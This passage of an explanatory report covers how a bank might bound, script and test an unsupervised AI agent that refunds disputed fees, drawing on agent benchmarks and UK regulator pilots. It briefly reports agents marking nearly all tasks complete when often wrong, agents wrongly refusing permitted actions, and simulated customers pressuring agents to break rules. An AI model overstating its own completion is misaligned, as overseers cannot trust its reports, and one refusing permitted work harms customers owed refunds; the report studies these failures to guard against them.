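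Assessors go through every category, even if they see no risk in it, and rate each hazard by its severity and probability. Khlaaf leaves estimating those probabilities to future research. The categories are also better for finding hazards than for setting limits, because many of them have no set of permitted values. For example, age is on the list, so the bank should check whether the agent wrongly refuses older customers more often than younger ones, rather than add an "under 65" row to its ODD.

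Hsu and colleagues' profile is closer to a form that a bank could fill in. It defines an ODD by the use case, data, operational scope, customer population, jurisdiction and cost of failure. The working draft lists 52 candidate use cases in nine business lines, including payments, insurance and financial crime, and Hsu and colleagues expect the list to grow. Numbering the use cases makes some limits easy to state. For example, a market research agent should refuse a request to act on a margin call (a demand that an investor deposit more money) because that is a different use case.

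A use case is still a broad unit. Two banks could choose the same number and set very different limits on amounts or customers, so the number cannot replace a table like the refund agent's. Cost of failure helps the bank decide how strict the other limits should be, but it is not a condition an agent can check before acting. Hsu and colleagues also acknowledge that some deployments have no definite ODD. On a platform where staff keep creating new agents and tools, one profile for the whole platform would be too broad to restrict anything. They therefore propose limiting what any agent built there can do and giving each agent its own profile.

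Kang and colleagues give the most formal version. They define the ODD of a network-defence agent as

ODD ⊆ *A* × *T* × *D* × *P*,

where *A* is the set of asset types, *T* of time periods, *D* of data-sensitivity levels and *P* of possible responses. The symbol × means every combination of one item from each set, and ⊆ means that the ODD contains only some of those combinations. Because each combination includes a response, the author can let the agent isolate a test machine and forbid it to isolate a customer-facing one. In the sample ODD, the agent may act during supervised normal operation but not during maintenance or migrations, and it may never revoke credentials across the whole organisation.

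The definition also allows exceptions. For example, it may temporarily let the agent isolate a production machine when there is a severe ransomware warning and the relevant systems have recently been confirmed as trustworthy. Such exceptions are useful in an emergency, but they expand what the agent may do based on evidence that an attacker may be trying to fake.

In a second scenario, maintenance puts a system's clock out of step. One-time login codes depend on synchronised clocks, so many legitimate logins fail. An agent with too much authority concludes that an attacker is trying stolen passwords and locks everybody out. Kang and colleagues would remove mass revocation from the agent's default powers and make it stop or only advise whenever a clock problem or maintenance flag is active. Neither scenario comes from a deployed system, and the pass or fail verdicts only illustrate how an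 audit might work. In both, the agent lacked information about a planned change, and a formal notation cannot supply that information.

### Deriving the conditions from data

When experts cannot say how attributes interact, recorded operation may show it. Christensen and colleagues treat each recorded condition as a point with one coordinate per attribute. An aircraft's state might have coordinates for height, speed and distance to another aircraft. Points known to belong in the ODD become *anchors*. For any new condition *x*, each anchor *x*ᵢ gives a score between 0 and 1:

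αᵢ(*x*) = exp(−½ (*x* − *x*ᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (*x* − *x*ᵢ)).

The score is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The matrix Σᵢ controls how quickly it falls along each attribute. It falls more slowly where anchors lie close together and more quickly around an isolated one, so a single unusual record does not admit a large region. The method then combines the scores of all *N* anchors:

α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α_N(*x*)).

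If two anchors give a condition scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest give nearly 0, its combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition is inside the ODD if this score reaches a threshold. Before setting the threshold, the method narrows the influence of anchors near any points known to be outside the ODD until those points score below a chosen limit. It then uses a reserved set of points inside the ODD to find a threshold that should exclude no more than, say, 10 per cent of similar future points.

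The researchers tested the method on the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using 622,110 and 385,925 anchors respectively. They already knew the correct ODDs, so they could check the results. More than 99 per cent of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the ODD. Accepting every test condition would have been right for only 79 per cent in the vertical part and 74 per cent in the horizontal part. But at the 10 per cent setting, the method accepted only 59 and 46 per cent of the conditions that were inside the ODD. The recorded data did not cover large parts of the known ODDs, and the 10 per cent limit applies only to conditions resembling those in the data.

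A simpler method draws the *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the points, like a rubber band around pins. The hull therefore includes any unsafe gap in the middle. When the researchers excluded one region of the vertical data, the hull wrongly accepted 54.7 per cent of test points from that region. Their method accepted 4.2 per cent, and 0.55 per cent when they also gave it examples of excluded points.

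The main weakness is that data show where a system has operated, not where it is safe. If the bank derived its ODD from past refunds and officers had often paid refunds on accounts with fraud flags, the derived ODD would include those accounts. It would also exclude rare but acceptable disputes. Christensen and colleagues did not test the effect of mislabelled points or of conditions that change after development. Results can also depend heavily on the settings when data are sparse. In an artificial test with five attributes and a fixed threshold, the overlap between the derived and true ODDs, as a share of their combined area, reached at most 2.9 per cent with the default setting and 59.1 per cent with another.

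Hundreds of thousands of anchors would also be harder to review than a six-row table. The researchers present the method as a supplement to expert judgement, most useful where experts know little.

### Adding probabilities

A list of permitted conditions does not show how often each one occurs, and Wiesbrock argues that without this information a statement such as "90 per cent accurate" is ambiguous. Suppose a program correctly recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs will report 94 per cent accuracy, while one who reverses the numbers will report 86 per cent. With Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the figure is 90.7 per cent.

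Wiesbrock's solution is a *probabilistically extended ontology*, which divides the ODD into classes so that every situation belongs to exactly one, and gives each class a probability. Ideally, the classes are fine enough that the system is equally likely to fail anywhere within a class, although Wiesbrock concedes that this is hardly achievable in practice.

The author enters how often each value occurs overall and adds rules about how attributes depend on one another. An algorithm then calculates the probability of every combination, because estimating each one directly would be unmanageable. Suppose half of all days are warm and it snows on 10 per cent of days. If the two were independent, 5 per cent of days would be both warm and snowy. A rule that it never snows on warm days reduces that figure to zero. To keep the totals correct, all the snow must fall on cold days, so 10 per cent of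 days are cold with snow, 40 per cent are cold without snow, and 50 per cent are warm without snow.

The author can specify looser relationships in a similar way. For example, temperature tends to rise towards midday and fall at night, so the author draws a curve, and the algorithm finds the probabilities that stay closest to it while preserving the overall frequencies. The author can also add random variation, because some middays are cold.

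Wiesbrock built a simplified railway model with weather, track, signals, a station, a forest and two roads crossing the line, and drew random scenes from it. An earlier research project used a rudimentary model of this kind to produce test scenes for an obstacle detector. Wiesbrock reports that even rough statistical models gave better results in experiments than choosing combinations without regard to how often they occur, but leaves a detailed trial and a comparison with conventional methods for later. Many of the model's probabilities are placeholders. For example, it assigns equal probability to all vehicle speeds, although drivers slow down near a crossing.

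The method still requires the handwritten list, because somebody has to choose the attributes and classes before assigning probabilities to them. The probabilities also do not indicate how much harm an error would do. Wiesbrock gives the example of a detector that may miss at most one in 100 million people on the tracks. It could meet that limit on average while missing people with dark skin twice as often as the limit allows, so he would require it to meet the limit for each group.

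The bank faces a similar problem with joint accounts. If the other holder has a vulnerability flag in one dispute in 5,000, a random sample of 1,000 disputes has about an 82 per cent chance of containing no such case. The bank is more likely to learn of that combination from an officer who already checks for it.

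## Writing the procedure and checking that the system follows it

Once a dispute is inside the ODD, the procedure sets out how the bank's agent should handle it, including details that officers would fill in from experience. In *SOP-Bench*, Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2026) found such details missing from a Texas health centre's instructions for registering patients. Two steps require staff to verify the patient's insurance, but neither explains how, or why staff should do it twice. A clerk who knows the work would probably manage, but the researchers, nearly all of whom work at Amazon, report that such instructions confuse language models.

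### The parts of a procedure

A usable procedure starts with an *entry check*, which confirms that the case is inside the ODD. It also lists the information the system needs and where to find it. It then gives the steps in a set order, because order can change the result. For example, an agent that pays a refund before checking the refund log will find its own payment there and could mistake it for an earlier refund.

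Decision rules need thresholds or lists that the system can apply to a recorded value. Nandi and colleagues contrast an instruction to calculate smoking risk by the "preferred methodology" with one that lists three permitted values: never, former and current. Limits on actions, such as how much the agent may pay and whether it may retry a failed payment, apply even when a decision rule favours the customer.

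The system stops work on a case at any step if a stopping condition is met. Escalation instructions name who receives the case and what information goes with it. The system also records enough for an auditor to reconstruct the decision, including which version of the procedure was in force that day.

The author also has to decide what triggers escalation. Safin and Balta distinguish escalation, which an agent starts when it judges that it should not continue, from a *checkpoint*, a fixed step at which the agent always pauses for a person. A checkpoint before every refund would bring back specialist review, but the author can make escalation nearly as predictable as a checkpoint by tying it to recorded facts instead of the agent's confidence. Hsu and colleagues describe an agent that closes low-scoring alerts about suspicious trades and escalates any alert that involves a restricted security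 or an unknown pattern. The agent can look up whether a security is restricted, but it has to use judgement to recognise an unknown pattern.

### The refund procedure

The bank's procedure for one dispute might read as follows.

1. Confirm that the customer has logged in and that the dispute is open. Otherwise, stop without paying.
2. Find the disputed fees in the transaction record. If the customer describes a different number of fees, go to step 9.
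3. Check the six ODD attributes and, on a joint account, the other holder's refunds and vulnerability flag. If any value is unknown or not permitted, go to step 9.
4. Apply the rule for each fee. Refund a late-payment fee if the payment arrived within two days of the due date, a cash-withdrawal fee if the bank owns the machine, and a foreign-transaction fee if the merchant is in the customer's own country.
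5. If the rules allow only some of the fees, go to step 9. If they allow none, give the customer the reason and offer an officer's decision. Go to step 9 if the customer accepts the offer and to step 10 if not.
6. Read the refund log and the fraud flag again. If either has changed, go to step 9.
7. Credit the exact amount, once, to the account that paid it. Never offer part of a fee or any other compensation.
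8. Read the account to confirm that the credit appears, then tell the customer and go to step 10. If it does not appear, do not pay again; go to step 9.
9. Send the dispute to an officer with the reason and the records found so far, and tell the customer that an officer will reply.
10. Log the values read, the rule applied, the result and the version of this procedure.

Three conditions override these steps at any point. If the customer asks for a person, or mentions a theft, a death or a serious illness, the agent goes to step 9. If the bank's records go offline, the agent stops making payments and switches to its safe fallback. If it has paid ten refunds within an hour, it stops paying until an officer restarts it.

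Step 4 contains the bank's policy. A compliance officer must approve the two-day threshold in advance, much as a physician signs a standing order, because no officer will look at the individual dispute. Step 5 gives a wrongly refused customer an easy way to reach an officer, because the bank might otherwise not notice the mistake. Step 6 covers a joint account whose holders both file disputes within the same minute. Without the second reading, two copies of the agent could each find an empty refund log and pay.

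### Acting on causes or on symptoms

Nuclear power plants changed how they write emergency procedures after operators acted on a wrong diagnosis. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A control room light showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and operators assumed that it had closed. They also saw a high water level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls pressure in the cooling system, and concluded that the system held too much water. They cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the reactor core melted.

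Emergency procedures at the time were largely *event-based*. The operator first identified what had happened, such as a broken pipe, and then followed the procedure for that event. This leads straight to the right remedy if the diagnosis is correct, but the steps may make things worse if it is wrong. Event-based procedures also give little help with unforeseen events or with two events at once.

After the accident, US regulators required plants to improve their emergency procedures, and the industry adopted *symptom-based* ones, in which operators act on measured conditions before they know the cause. For instance, if the cooling water comes too close to boiling, they keep the emergency supply running whether a valve has stuck or a pipe has broken. Many plants combine the two approaches. Operators follow the procedure for the event they have diagnosed while monitoring a short list of safety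 functions, such as core cooling. If one of these is in danger, restoring it takes priority.

An event-based rule suits an AI system when records can confirm the event. Step 4 of the refund procedure uses such a rule because records show when a payment arrived and who owns a cash machine. A symptom-based rule is safer when the system might misjudge the cause. In Kang and colleagues' ransomware scenario, a symptom-based procedure could have required the agent to copy the affected files and call an engineer whenever files changed unusually fast. That response does little harm whether the cause is ransomware or an approved migration.

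The limit of ten refunds an hour is also symptom-based. An agent that decides about 700 disputes a month would rarely reach it normally, so reaching it suggests that something is wrong, even if nobody yet knows what. But the limit applies whatever the cause. If the bank had mistakenly charged thousands of customers a fee, the limit would stop the agent even though many refunds were due.

A symptom-based rule also depends on measuring the right thing. The light at Three Mile Island showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. For the same reason, in step 8 the agent reads the account instead of relying on the payment system's acknowledgement.

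### Three ways to make a system follow the text

The bank could program the ten steps as ordinary software and use a language model only for narrow jobs, such as working out which fee a message refers to. The software would then always follow the steps in order and apply the limits, and the bank could test each branch as it would in any other program. However, somebody would have to program every branch and revise the code whenever the policy changes. Nandi and colleagues call traditional automation of this kind brittle and labour-intensive. In a typical failure, the model misreads a message and the software then follows the correct steps for the wrong fee. The system may also handle only a small share of requests, because any that the programmers did not foresee have to go to an officer.

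Alternatively, the bank could include the procedure in a language model's instructions and give the model tools for reading records and paying refunds. Officers could then edit the text themselves, and the agent could handle a customer who changes the subject or gives information in an unexpected order. But nothing forces the model to follow the text. *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists skipped checks, premature actions and incorrect refusals as typical failures. It attributes these partly to the length of the rules, which run to about 10,000 characters for its banking tasks and compete with the conversation for the model's attention.

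The bank could also keep the language model but put fixed rules between it and the payment system. The model proposes a refund, and a separate program checks the amount, the account and the refund log before any money moves. The program blocks a $500 refund regardless of why the model proposed it. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a fraud system that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds but can act only within preset rules. An assessor should also confirm that such a control is running, since a bank may have documented it without switching it on.

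Rules enforced outside the AI system can check only what a program can read. *LEANGUARD* (2026) applies rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to customer-service agents. It replayed recorded conversations through the rules but could not check whether customers had consented to each action, so its count of unauthorised actions is a minimum. Rules that check payments also miss wrongly refused refunds, because an agent that refuses a refund never calls the payment system.

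Rules that are too rigid also block valid actions. Yu and colleagues argue that customers change their goals during a conversation and that evidence can arrive in several acceptable orders. Their software therefore directs the model's attention to the current step and records deviations without blocking them. They still recommend firm barriers for irreversible actions.

The refund procedure is short enough for the bank to combine these methods. Fixed software can run the checks and the payment, while a language model reads the customer's messages and writes the replies. A separate rule in the payment system can enforce the $50 limit in case either fails. Having a language model run the whole procedure makes more sense when a procedure is longer and has many exceptions, provided tests show that the model follows it.

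### How well language models follow procedures

*SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a test in which a program can check whether an agent follows the rules. It has more than 900 cases in seven kinds of customer service, including banking and healthcare. The agent receives the rules in ordinary language, and the program contains the same rules as code. The agent should carry out the requests that meet the conditions and refuse the others.

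*AgentOrca* (Li et al., 2025), the first version of the work, explains the three requirements an agent must meet to pass a case. The agent must not take an action whose conditions are unmet, the final state of the database must match the program's, and the agent must have made every required check beforehand. The last requirement rules out lucky guesses, so an agent that transfers money without looking up the balance fails even if the account held enough.

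In 2025, several leading models passed only 30 to 50 per cent of cases. Performance also fell when simulated customers tried to talk the agent out of the rules. More recent results are much better. Yu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a low-cost model, the same banking rules in three forms, with these results on 125 tasks:

| How the model received the rules | All tasks passed | Correct refusals (86 tasks) | Correct actions (39 tasks) |
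|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's original prose | 70.4% | 68.6% | 74.4% |
| A program-like text with explicit checks | 86.4% | 93.0% | 71.8% |
| The same text, shown one part at a time | 92.8% | 100% | 76.9% |

The researchers left out nine tasks that no earlier system had passed, at least some of them because of faults in the simulator. If those count as failures, the best score falls to 86.6 per cent. Almost all the improvement came from refusals. Even in the best setup, the agent failed nearly a quarter of the tasks in which it should have acted, so a bank that looked only for improper payments would miss most of the agent's remaining errors.

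The model passed 88.0 per cent when Yu and colleagues put the program's checks, order and instructions back into prose, so the improvement did not depend on writing the rules as code. When they only added the missing instructions for each check to the original text, the model passed 76.8 per cent, and the difference from the original could be due to chance. An organisation can therefore improve results considerably by rearranging its procedure so that each rule appears next to the way to check it and the evidence to record.

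Showing the model one part of the procedure at a time helped only stronger models. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 88.2 to 92.9 per cent on 819 tasks across all seven kinds of service. But on the banking tasks, it lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 75.2 to 48.8 per cent, partly because that model kept making checks after completing the task. An organisation that changes its model should therefore test the procedure again, even if the text stays the same.

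Nandi and colleagues' SOP-Bench, a separate benchmark with a similar name, covers more varied work. Its 2,411 tasks come from 12 business domains and include classifying dangerous goods, inspecting aircraft and registering patients. Experts wrote the procedures, and an AI model generated the tools and data, which people then checked. The procedures deliberately include ambiguous instructions and irrelevant details. The first version, *SOP-Bench* (2025), reported average success rates of 27 and 48 per cent for two types of agent. In the 2026 version, Claude 4 Opus had the highest average, 72.4 per cent. The newest model tested, Claude Opus 4.5, dates from 2025, so current models may do better.

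That average covers large differences between domains. The best result ranged from 57 per cent for checking the identity of business customers to 100 per cent for registering patients. Procedures with more steps and decision points were not always harder. Agents did well on a fraud procedure with 28 steps and 12 decision points but badly on a video-labelling procedure with 8 and 2. The video procedure had a longer text and came with 26 tools, though the task needed only six. Removing the other 20 raised one model's success rate from 20.8 to 37 per cent, so a bank should not give its refund agent tools for closing accounts or changing addresses, even if it never expects the agent to use them.

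The agents also rarely detected their own failures. Claude 4 Opus marked at least 99 per cent of tasks as complete in every domain, including one where it was right only 27 per cent of the time. An agent's report that it has finished is therefore poor evidence that it followed the procedure.

The τ-bench benchmarks test agents in conversation. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched the original in June 2024. A simulated customer makes requests of an airline or a shop, and the agent has a written policy and tools for changing bookings or orders. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) considers it well suited to measuring reliability because the policies contain explicit rules, such as those on refunds and change fees. The leading 2025 models on Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard scored 56 per cent.

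The second edition, τ²-bench, added telephone support, in which customers must carry out some steps themselves. The version that *LEANGUARD* used has 278 tasks. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), the agent must refuse requests that break the policy and carry out permitted ones correctly, and it is scored on both the final database and what it told the customer.

The third edition includes a harder banking test, where the agent must first find the relevant rules. According to ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026), the bank's knowledge base has 698 documents, and an average task involves about 19 of them and nine to ten tool calls. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 25.5 per cent of tasks in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 on 37.4 per cent in May. In newer results from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking organisation, Qwen3.8 Max scored highest at 51.3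 per cent, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7 per cent. Differences in how the two organisations ran the test may account for part of the rise.

Having to search for the rules probably explains part of the gap between about 50 per cent here and more than 90 per cent on SOPBench, although the tasks differ in other ways too. The bank can avoid that difficulty by giving its agent one complete procedure for refunds instead of access to every manual. It could also let the agent write its own steps. Guan, Liu and Cao report in *SupChain-Bench* that a system which did so for supply-chain tasks used its tools more consistently than the alternatives they tested. But nobody would have approved those steps in advance, and advance approval is the main reason to have a procedure when the agent works unsupervised.

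### Reliability over repeated trials

An agent that handles a case correctly once may fail on the same case the next time. Researchers measure this with *pass^k*, the probability that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass^k = *p*ᵏ.

An agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time completes eight independent trials without error only 66 per cent of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). *τ-Rec* (2026) tests agents that make recommendations. The best model succeeded on 57 per cent of single attempts, and every model scored lower when it had to succeed two or four times in a row.

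The same multiplication applies to steps within a case. If a case has ten steps and each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, all ten succeed about 90 per cent of the time. To complete 99 per cent of cases without error, the agent would need to succeed at each step about 99.9 per cent of the time. This is easier to achieve when fixed software runs most of the steps, because only the few that use a language model are then likely to vary.

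In practice, steps are not always independent. A later step may catch an earlier mistake, as step 8 can when a payment fails. The number of steps is also only a rough guide to difficulty. In a small trial with 19 tasks and nine models, *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that success fell sharply from short to medium-length tasks. Success was higher on the longest tasks than on the medium ones because some of the longest involved a kind of work that was easier for the agents.

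Even a very reliable agent is unlikely to keep a perfect record at high volume. If the refund agent decides 700 disputes a month and is right 99.9 per cent of the time, it has about an even chance of making at least one error each month. The bank should therefore plan to find and correct errors.

The average success rate also does not show whether errors are concentrated in particular disputes. Suppose the agent is right 95 per cent of the time. If every dispute carries the same 5 per cent risk of error, the agent will get 66 per cent of disputes right in all eight of eight trials. If it always succeeds on 95 per cent of disputes and always fails on the rest, that figure will be 95 per cent. The bank can distinguish these cases by running each test dispute several times. If the agent keeps failing on the same disputes, such as those in which the customer paid from another bank, the bank can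 exclude that kind of dispute from the ODD.

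## Testing the boundary before release

Before the bank withdraws review, it has to test whether the agent keeps to the ODD and the procedure. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 past disputes and gets 998 right. Its accuracy is 99.8 per cent whether the two errors were ordinary disputes that it decided wrongly or disputes that it should have escalated. Wrong decisions would suggest a fault in the decision rules or in how the model reads messages, while missed escalations would suggest a fault in the entry check.

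### Three measurements and one error rate

The bank should therefore measure three rates separately. The *error inside* is how often the agent gets a dispute wrong when the dispute is inside the ODD. The *share missed* is the proportion of out-of-domain disputes that it decides instead of escalating. The *error outside* is how often it gets those missed disputes wrong. Together they give the share of all disputes that end in an error no officer reviews:

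unreviewed error = (share inside × error inside) + (share outside × share missed × error outside).

Suppose 2 per cent of disputes are outside the ODD, the agent misses 10 per cent of those, and it errs on 20 per cent of the ones it misses. If its error rate inside the ODD is 0.1 per cent, its total error rate is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 10% × 20% = 0.138 per cent. If the share outside rises to 10 per cent, perhaps because the bank starts sending business customers' disputes to the same agent, the total more than doubles to 0.29 per cent, even though the software is the same.

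In the same calculation, about 70 per cent of errors occur on disputes inside the ODD when 2 per cent of disputes are outside it. If that share rises to 10 per cent, about 70 per cent of errors come from outside disputes that the entry check missed, so the bank would gain more from improving the check than from improving the system's decisions.

The agent's error on out-of-domain disputes is the hardest of the three to measure, because a good entry check lets few of them through. The bank can switch off the check in a test copy and see how the agent decides these disputes, but those that get past a working check may be harder than average. A cautious bank can assume that the agent gets every dispute the check misses wrong.

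The formula does not count *false escalations*, in which the agent sends an officer a dispute it could have decided. They cause no unreviewed errors, but they reduce coverage. An agent that escalated everything would have a perfect error rate but no coverage. SmartGuideline, a tool that answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines, shows the trade-off. It was tested in the AI Airlock, a programme in which developers test medical AI with advice from the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), an early version produced no hallucinations, or invented statements, in 413 tests, but it failed to answer 35 of the questions. Its strict safety rules made it struggle with questions that were worded slightly differently. A later version, with more drug information,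 failed to answer only 5 of 436.

### Choosing the cases

Mistakes are common at limits, where a programmer may have written "less than $50" instead of "$50 or less". The bank should therefore use *boundary-value testing*, which tries values on each side of every limit and exactly on it: disputes of $49.99, $50.00 and $50.01, and fraud records last updated 59, 60 and 61 minutes ago. Limits that depend on a sum or a date need extra cases, such as two fees of $25.00 and $25.01, or a refund made on 29 February of the previous year. For an attribute with a list of values, the tester tries every permitted value, a forbidden one and a blank.

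Each of these tests should violate only one condition. If a dispute exceeds $50 and the account also has a fraud flag, the agent may escalate it because of the flag even if its rule about amounts doesn't work.

Wording needs similar tests, since customers can state the same facts in many ways. SmartGuideline answered a question about the "signs that indicate need for referral" for venous leg ulcers, but gave no answer when a tester asked for the "referral criteria". The bank should write several versions of each test dispute, including some that mention a death or a theft only in passing.

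Some faults appear only when particular values occur together. Six attributes with three values each have 3⁶ = 729 combinations, which may be too many for officers to check by hand. *Pairwise testing* requires only that every pair of values from different attributes appear in at least one test. The following 12 tests cover all 135 such pairs. Every dispute in the table is inside the ODD, so the agent should decide it.

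| Test | Fee type | Total | Customer | Last refund | Fees | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late payment | $5 | First joint holder | 13 months ago | 1 | Line |
| 2 | Cash withdrawal | $25 | Second joint holder | Never | 2 | Line |
| 3 | Foreign | $50 | Sole holder | Never | 1 | Paragraph |
| 4 | Late payment | $50 | Second joint holder | 3 years ago | 2 | Paragraph |
| 5 | Cash withdrawal | $5 | Sole holder | 13 months ago | 3 | Paragraph |
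| 6 | Foreign | $25 | First joint holder | 13 months ago | 2 | Page |
| 7 | Late payment | $25 | Sole holder | 3 years ago | 3 | Line |
| 8 | Cash withdrawal | $50 | First joint holder | Never | 3 | Page |
| 9 | Foreign | $5 | Second joint holder | 3 years ago | 1 | Page |
| 10 | Late payment | $5 | Sole holder | Never | 2 | Page |
| 11 | Cash withdrawal | $25 | First joint holder | 3 years ago | 1 | Paragraph |
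| 12 | Foreign | $50 | Second joint holder | 13 months ago | 3 | Line |

Any two columns contain all nine pairs of values. Covering them all takes at least nine tests, because each test includes only one pair of values for any two attributes.

Pairwise testing can miss a fault that occurs only when three values are combined. The table contains no dispute in which a second joint holder contests three cash-withdrawal fees, although it includes each pair of those values. There are 540 possible sets of three values, and 12 tests can cover at most 240 of them. Pairwise testing also covers only the attributes and values that somebody listed.

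To get more varied cases, the bank can generate scenarios from the ODD. Christensen and colleagues distinguish a *logical scenario*, which gives ranges, from a *concrete scenario*, which gives a starting value for every attribute. Flying at night in rain is a logical scenario, with a time between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. and precipitation above zero. A concrete scenario might start at 11 p.m. with a particular amount of rain. Wiesbrock generates railway tests similarly, first selecting classes such as "short" and "very curved" for each piece of track and then drawing exact lengths and curves from the ranges for those classes.

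The bank cannot use cases chosen to expose faults to estimate how often the agent will err in service, because the error rate depends on the mix of cases, as in Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs. It needs a random sample of real disputes, or generated cases in the same proportions as in service.

Wiesbrock also describes how to reuse old results by reweighting them. Suppose half of the bank's test disputes involve joint accounts, and the agent errs on 1 per cent of those and 0.1 per cent of the rest. The error rate in the test is 0.55 per cent. If joint accounts make up only a tenth of real disputes, the reweighted rate is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.19 per cent. Reweighting also changes the statistical uncertainty, and it cannot help with a kind of dispute that nobody tested.

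### What a test without failures proves

Suppose the agent decides *n* randomly chosen disputes and makes no errors. Its true error rate may still be above zero, because an agent with error rate *p* passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bank can rule out any rate so high that a perfect result would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest rate that remains is the 95 per cent upper bound, which it finds by setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05:

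*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 250 cases without an error, the upper bound is 1.2 per cent, and after 1,250 it is 0.24 per cent. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the bank would need about 30,000 cases without an error. An agent that decides 700 disputes a month would take more than three and a half years to handle that many.

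The later version of SmartGuideline produced no hallucinations in 436 answers, compared with 23 in 436 from ChatGPT-4o. By this formula, its true rate could be as high as 0.7 per cent, or about 70 in 10,000 answers. The developers gave hallucinations the lowest score for likelihood because none had occurred. They also gave them the lowest score for severity, but a test without hallucinations cannot show how much harm one would do. According to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, participants warned that even a low error rate before release can put many patients at risk once a product is widely used.

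The bound also depends on the cases being independent and typical of real use. SmartGuideline's developers submitted 1,000 questions ten times each to check whether the answers were consistent. This produced 10,000 answers but covered only 1,000 questions, so it could not replace a test with 10,000 different questions. Cases from a single period may also be unrepresentative. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes Octopath, software that examines tissue slides for cancer. Its sensitivity was about 91 per cent but varied noticeably from week to week as the patients changed.

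A random sample may also include too few rare cases. If 2 per cent of disputes are outside the ODD, a random sample of 1,250 contains only about 25 of them. Even if the agent escalates all 25, the upper bound on the share missed is 11 per cent. The bank should therefore collect disputes outside the ODD separately. If it collects 300 and the agent escalates them all, the bound falls to 1 per cent.

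Suppose the agent makes no errors on 1,250 disputes inside the ODD and misses none of 300 outside it. The upper bounds, each at 95 per cent confidence, are then 0.24 per cent for the error rate inside and 1 per cent for the miss rate outside. If the bank assumes that every missed dispute would end in an error, the unreviewed error is at most 0.98 × 0.24% + 0.02 × 1% × 100%, or about 0.25 per cent. Each bound has up to a 5 per cent chance of being too low, so the bank can be at least 90 per cent confident in the total, provided the share of disputes outside the ODD stays at 2 per cent.

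A requirement of zero errors also rejects many good systems. A bank that wants to show an error rate below 1 per cent could require 300 cases without an error. But an agent with a true rate of 0.5 per cent, which is good enough, would pass that test only 22 per cent of the time. Wiesbrock gives a formula for planning a test that allows some errors:

*n* ≥ (*z*₁√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₂√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))² / (*p*₀ − *p*)²,

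where *p*₀ is the limit and *p* is the rate the bank expects. The number *z*₁ depends on how often the bank is willing to fail a good system (0.84 for 20 per cent of the time), and *z*₂ on how often it is willing to pass a bad one (1.64 for 5 per cent). With an expected rate of 0.5 per cent and a limit of 1 per cent, the bank needs about 2,000 cases and can accept up to 12 errors.

The bank has to choose the number of cases and the pass mark before testing starts. If it stops as soon as the results look good, the calculation is no longer valid. It also needs new cases whenever it corrects the agent after a failure, because the agent may now do well on the disputes it was tested on but badly on similar ones.

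### When specialists provide the right answers

To count errors, the tester needs to know the right answers. Bank records can show when a payment arrived, but for many tasks the only available reference is what specialists decided. The tester then measures concordance, or how often the system agrees with the specialists, which can favour the less accurate system. Suppose officers decide 95 per cent of disputes correctly. An agent that was always right would agree with them only 95 per cent of the time, so a bank that required 98 per cent concordance would reject it and accept an agent that had learned to copy the officers' decisions, including their mistakes.

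Octopath, for example, found 32 per cent more dividing cells than pathologists did, and molecular staining suggested that a high proportion of its detections were real. Many of those correct detections would count as errors if the software were judged by its agreement with pathologists. MHRA presents the result as an illustration, not as proof that the software is better. It concludes that measures of agreement may suit cases where the specialists' answers are imperfect, while measures of accuracy need a reliable reference.

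Before comparing the agent with officers, the bank should have several officers decide the same disputes separately, much as it did to test the wording of the ODD. If the officers agree on only 90 per cent of the disputes, it makes little sense to require the agent to match one of them on 98 per cent. Even when the officers all agree, they may be making the same mistake, for example because they had the same training. The bank can find such mistakes only by checking some answers against independent evidence, such as the card network's records.

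A second AI system is not a dependable substitute for specialists, because it may share the first system's errors or make its own. The MHRA reports that, in the Airlock pilot, Philips Healthcare used one language model to generate radiology reports and another to judge summaries of them. Two radiologists each assessed 70 summaries. They agreed with the AI judge on accuracy in 105 of the 140 assessments and on completeness in 91. The judge gave higher scores to summaries that included recommendations, even inappropriate ones such as surgery that a radiologist would not normally suggest.

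The specialists' own error rate is a fairer standard than perfection. When Airlock experts discussed software that transcribes consultations, some wanted fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians acknowledged that they could not guarantee this themselves. The experts proposed judging errors by both frequency and severity, so a wrongly recorded allergy would count for more than a misspelt street name.

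### From test results to a safety case

Test results become part of a safety case when they support a specific claim about harm. The University of York's method for doing this is AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Its users begin with the hazards of the whole system and derive requirements for the part that learned from data. In the refund agent, that part is the language model that reads messages. One hazard is that it overlooks a mention of a death, so that a bereaved customer never reaches an officer. The method has six stages:

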